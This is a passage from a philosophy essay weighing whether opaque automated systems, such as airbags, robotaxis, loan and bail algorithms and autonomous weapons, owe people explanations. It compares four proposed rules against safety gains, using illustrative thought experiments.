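Purves and colleagues do not propose an absolute ban either. They regard a weapon's failure to act for the right reasons as a pro tanto objection, which could be outweighed if, for instance, autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their discussion of landmines shows how easily this could happen. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection that does not apply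 to the ordinary mine, but also that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement.

Suppose that an ordinary minefield and a more advanced one would each kill ten soldiers, but the ordinary mines would also kill 30 civilians and the advanced mines only two. Nobody should choose the ordinary mines just to avoid letting a machine choose whom to kill. Purves and colleagues can agree, since they can say that saving 28 lives outweighs their objection. But the case also gives us reason to doubt that the objection is serious, because the people who lay the mines can have a good reason to spare civilians, and the advanced mines allow them to act on it.

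Purves and Jenkins later gave a different account with Michael Skerker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other people, who can understand the value of a human life. On this view, an army that sends a machine to kill them disrespects them. This explains why weapons are special better than the earlier argument does, because cyclists haven't given up this right to anyone. But it doesn't show that the disrespect matters more than the lives a more accurate weapon would spare, and making the weapon explicable would not remove the disrespect.

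### Is there any reason to single out these decisions?

Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people generally have a right to an explanation, and they also object to drawing lines of this kind. They argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of social and natural science policy, and that this difference is unwarranted.

Suppose a health service uses a complicated statistical model to decide to screen people for a disease from the age of 50. A woman of 49 is not screened and dies of the disease. The decision was at least as serious for her as a refused loan is for Ana, yet few people would say that the health service had violated a right by relying on a model that nobody could fully explain.

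The objection works against rules that apply only to machines, such as Article 22 of the GDPR. It is less effective against Robbins, whose rule also covers people, or Vredenburgh, whose argument in *The Right to Explanation* does not single out algorithms, because a bureaucracy can be just as opaque. Cordasco and Véliz also treat human and automated decisions alike.

Another relevant difference between the two women is that only the woman of 49 was subject to a rule she could read. The health service used its model to set a rule that anyone could understand. She could know exactly why she had received no invitation, and could pay for a test or campaign for a lower age limit. Ana's bank applies the opaque system to her directly, so she has no rule to read. This justifies asking more of the bank, but it does not completely answer Karlan and Kugelberg. Vredenburgh thinks people are owed the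 reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself, and the health service might be unable to say why 50 came out better than 49 in its model.

### Four lines and six cases

These arguments suggest four rules for deciding when an opaque system is unacceptable. The first takes Robbins's distinction between outputs and adds that someone must be able to check the result before it does harm. The second forbids opaque systems from exercising authority over people, meaning enforcing an institution's rules on them. The third forbids them from making decisions that aim to harm someone.

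The fourth forbids them wherever the decision could be based on a wrongful reason. Robbins argues that if an algorithm labels someone a dangerous criminal because of their race, their race does not justify the decision, even if the person is dangerous.

In the table, an opaque system makes each decision, and "yes" means that the rule would forbid it.

| Decision | Nobody can check it in time | It exercises authority | It aims at harm | It could rest on a wrongful ground |
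|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating an airbag | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reading a cancer scan | Only when it gives the all-clear | No | No | Rarely |
| Driving a robotaxi | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Refusing a loan | Yes | Yes, if people can't realistically avoid the lender | No | Yes |
| Refusing bail | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Firing an autonomous weapon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The rules conflict most over the robotaxi, which two forbid and two allow. The other striking conflict is over the weapon. The second rule would forbid the police to use an opaque system to decide whom to arrest, but it does not forbid an army to use a similar system to kill enemy soldiers, because they are not under the army's authority.

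Keeping the **checking** rule would sacrifice the most safety. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so nobody could check the decision first. If an opaque controller saved 50 more people a year than an explicable one, the rule would require the city to let those people die. If defenders relaxed the rule to allow checks after the event, S would pass too, because people can count its crashes, and the rule would amount to little more than judging systems by their outcomes.

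The **authority** rule may require giving up very little. For predicting rearrest, three simple rules did about as well as COMPAS, so courts might be able to do without opaque systems and lose no safety. Lenders would lose more, because the newest opaque models now outperform simpler ones on tables of data. But the authority rule ignores equally serious decisions that involve no authority, such as the weapon's.

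The **aiming at harm** rule covers the weapon but permits a bank to refuse people because of their ethnicity, since the bank wants to avoid losses rather than hurt them. Bail is disputed because a court deprives defendants of their liberty on purpose, but not to make them suffer. On the figures for the slow soldier and the accurate weapon, keeping this rule would mean 150 more wrong targets in every 1,000 attacks. The actual harm would often be smaller, because an army that is unsure of a target can hold its fire, whereas a car in traffic has to act. It would be greatest when the attack was needed to stop other people from being killed.

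The **wrongful grounds** rule would forbid more than any other except the checking rule. It is easier to apply than it looks, because people can know what information an opaque system receives without knowing how the system uses it. An airbag controller that measures only the force of the impact and the weight on the seat can't respond to a passenger's ethnicity. But a robotaxi's cameras show what pedestrians look like, and a loan application contains a name and an address, which can stand in for ethnicity. In a cancer scan, a patient's ethnicity might be a legitimate medical consideration.

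If the council followed this rule, 20 more people would die each year, including some of the people the rule was meant to protect. In the example where S brakes later for an ethnic minority of 100,000 people, on average five of them die each year under S and six under E. They might reasonably prefer that the council accept S and make the company correct the fault, rather than refuse S for their sake.

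### Bail as the hardest case

Refusing bail is the best candidate for a decision that must always be explained, because three of the four rules clearly forbid using an opaque system for it and the fourth arguably does. The defendant can also reply to an explanation, unlike a pedestrian in front of a car. But a city might search for a good interpretable model and find that an opaque system would still prevent 30 more violent crimes a year.

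The court could get some of that benefit without jailing anyone for unexplained reasons. Following Buijsman's idea of giving opaque AI a different role, it could let the system approve releases and have a judge decide the remaining cases independently, giving reasons for every refusal. The court would have to check that the system was not approving some groups more readily than others. As long as this option exists, a firm rule against unexplained detention would lead to far fewer than 30 additional violent crimes.

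To be absolute, the rule would have to hold even if no such option worked and the opaque system would prevent hundreds of murders. Its defenders could say that the state itself jails the defendant but only fails to prevent the murders. That is a reason to demand a much larger safety gain than for a robotaxi, but it doesn't show that no gain could be enough. Purves and colleagues accept that saving lives can outweigh their objection to machines that kill, and being killed is worse than being held without an explanation.

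A legislature could still ban opaque bail systems without exception. If courts could make exceptions for large safety gains, they would have to rely on forecasts from the companies selling the systems, and a defendant jailed because of a false forecast would have no stated reasons to challenge.
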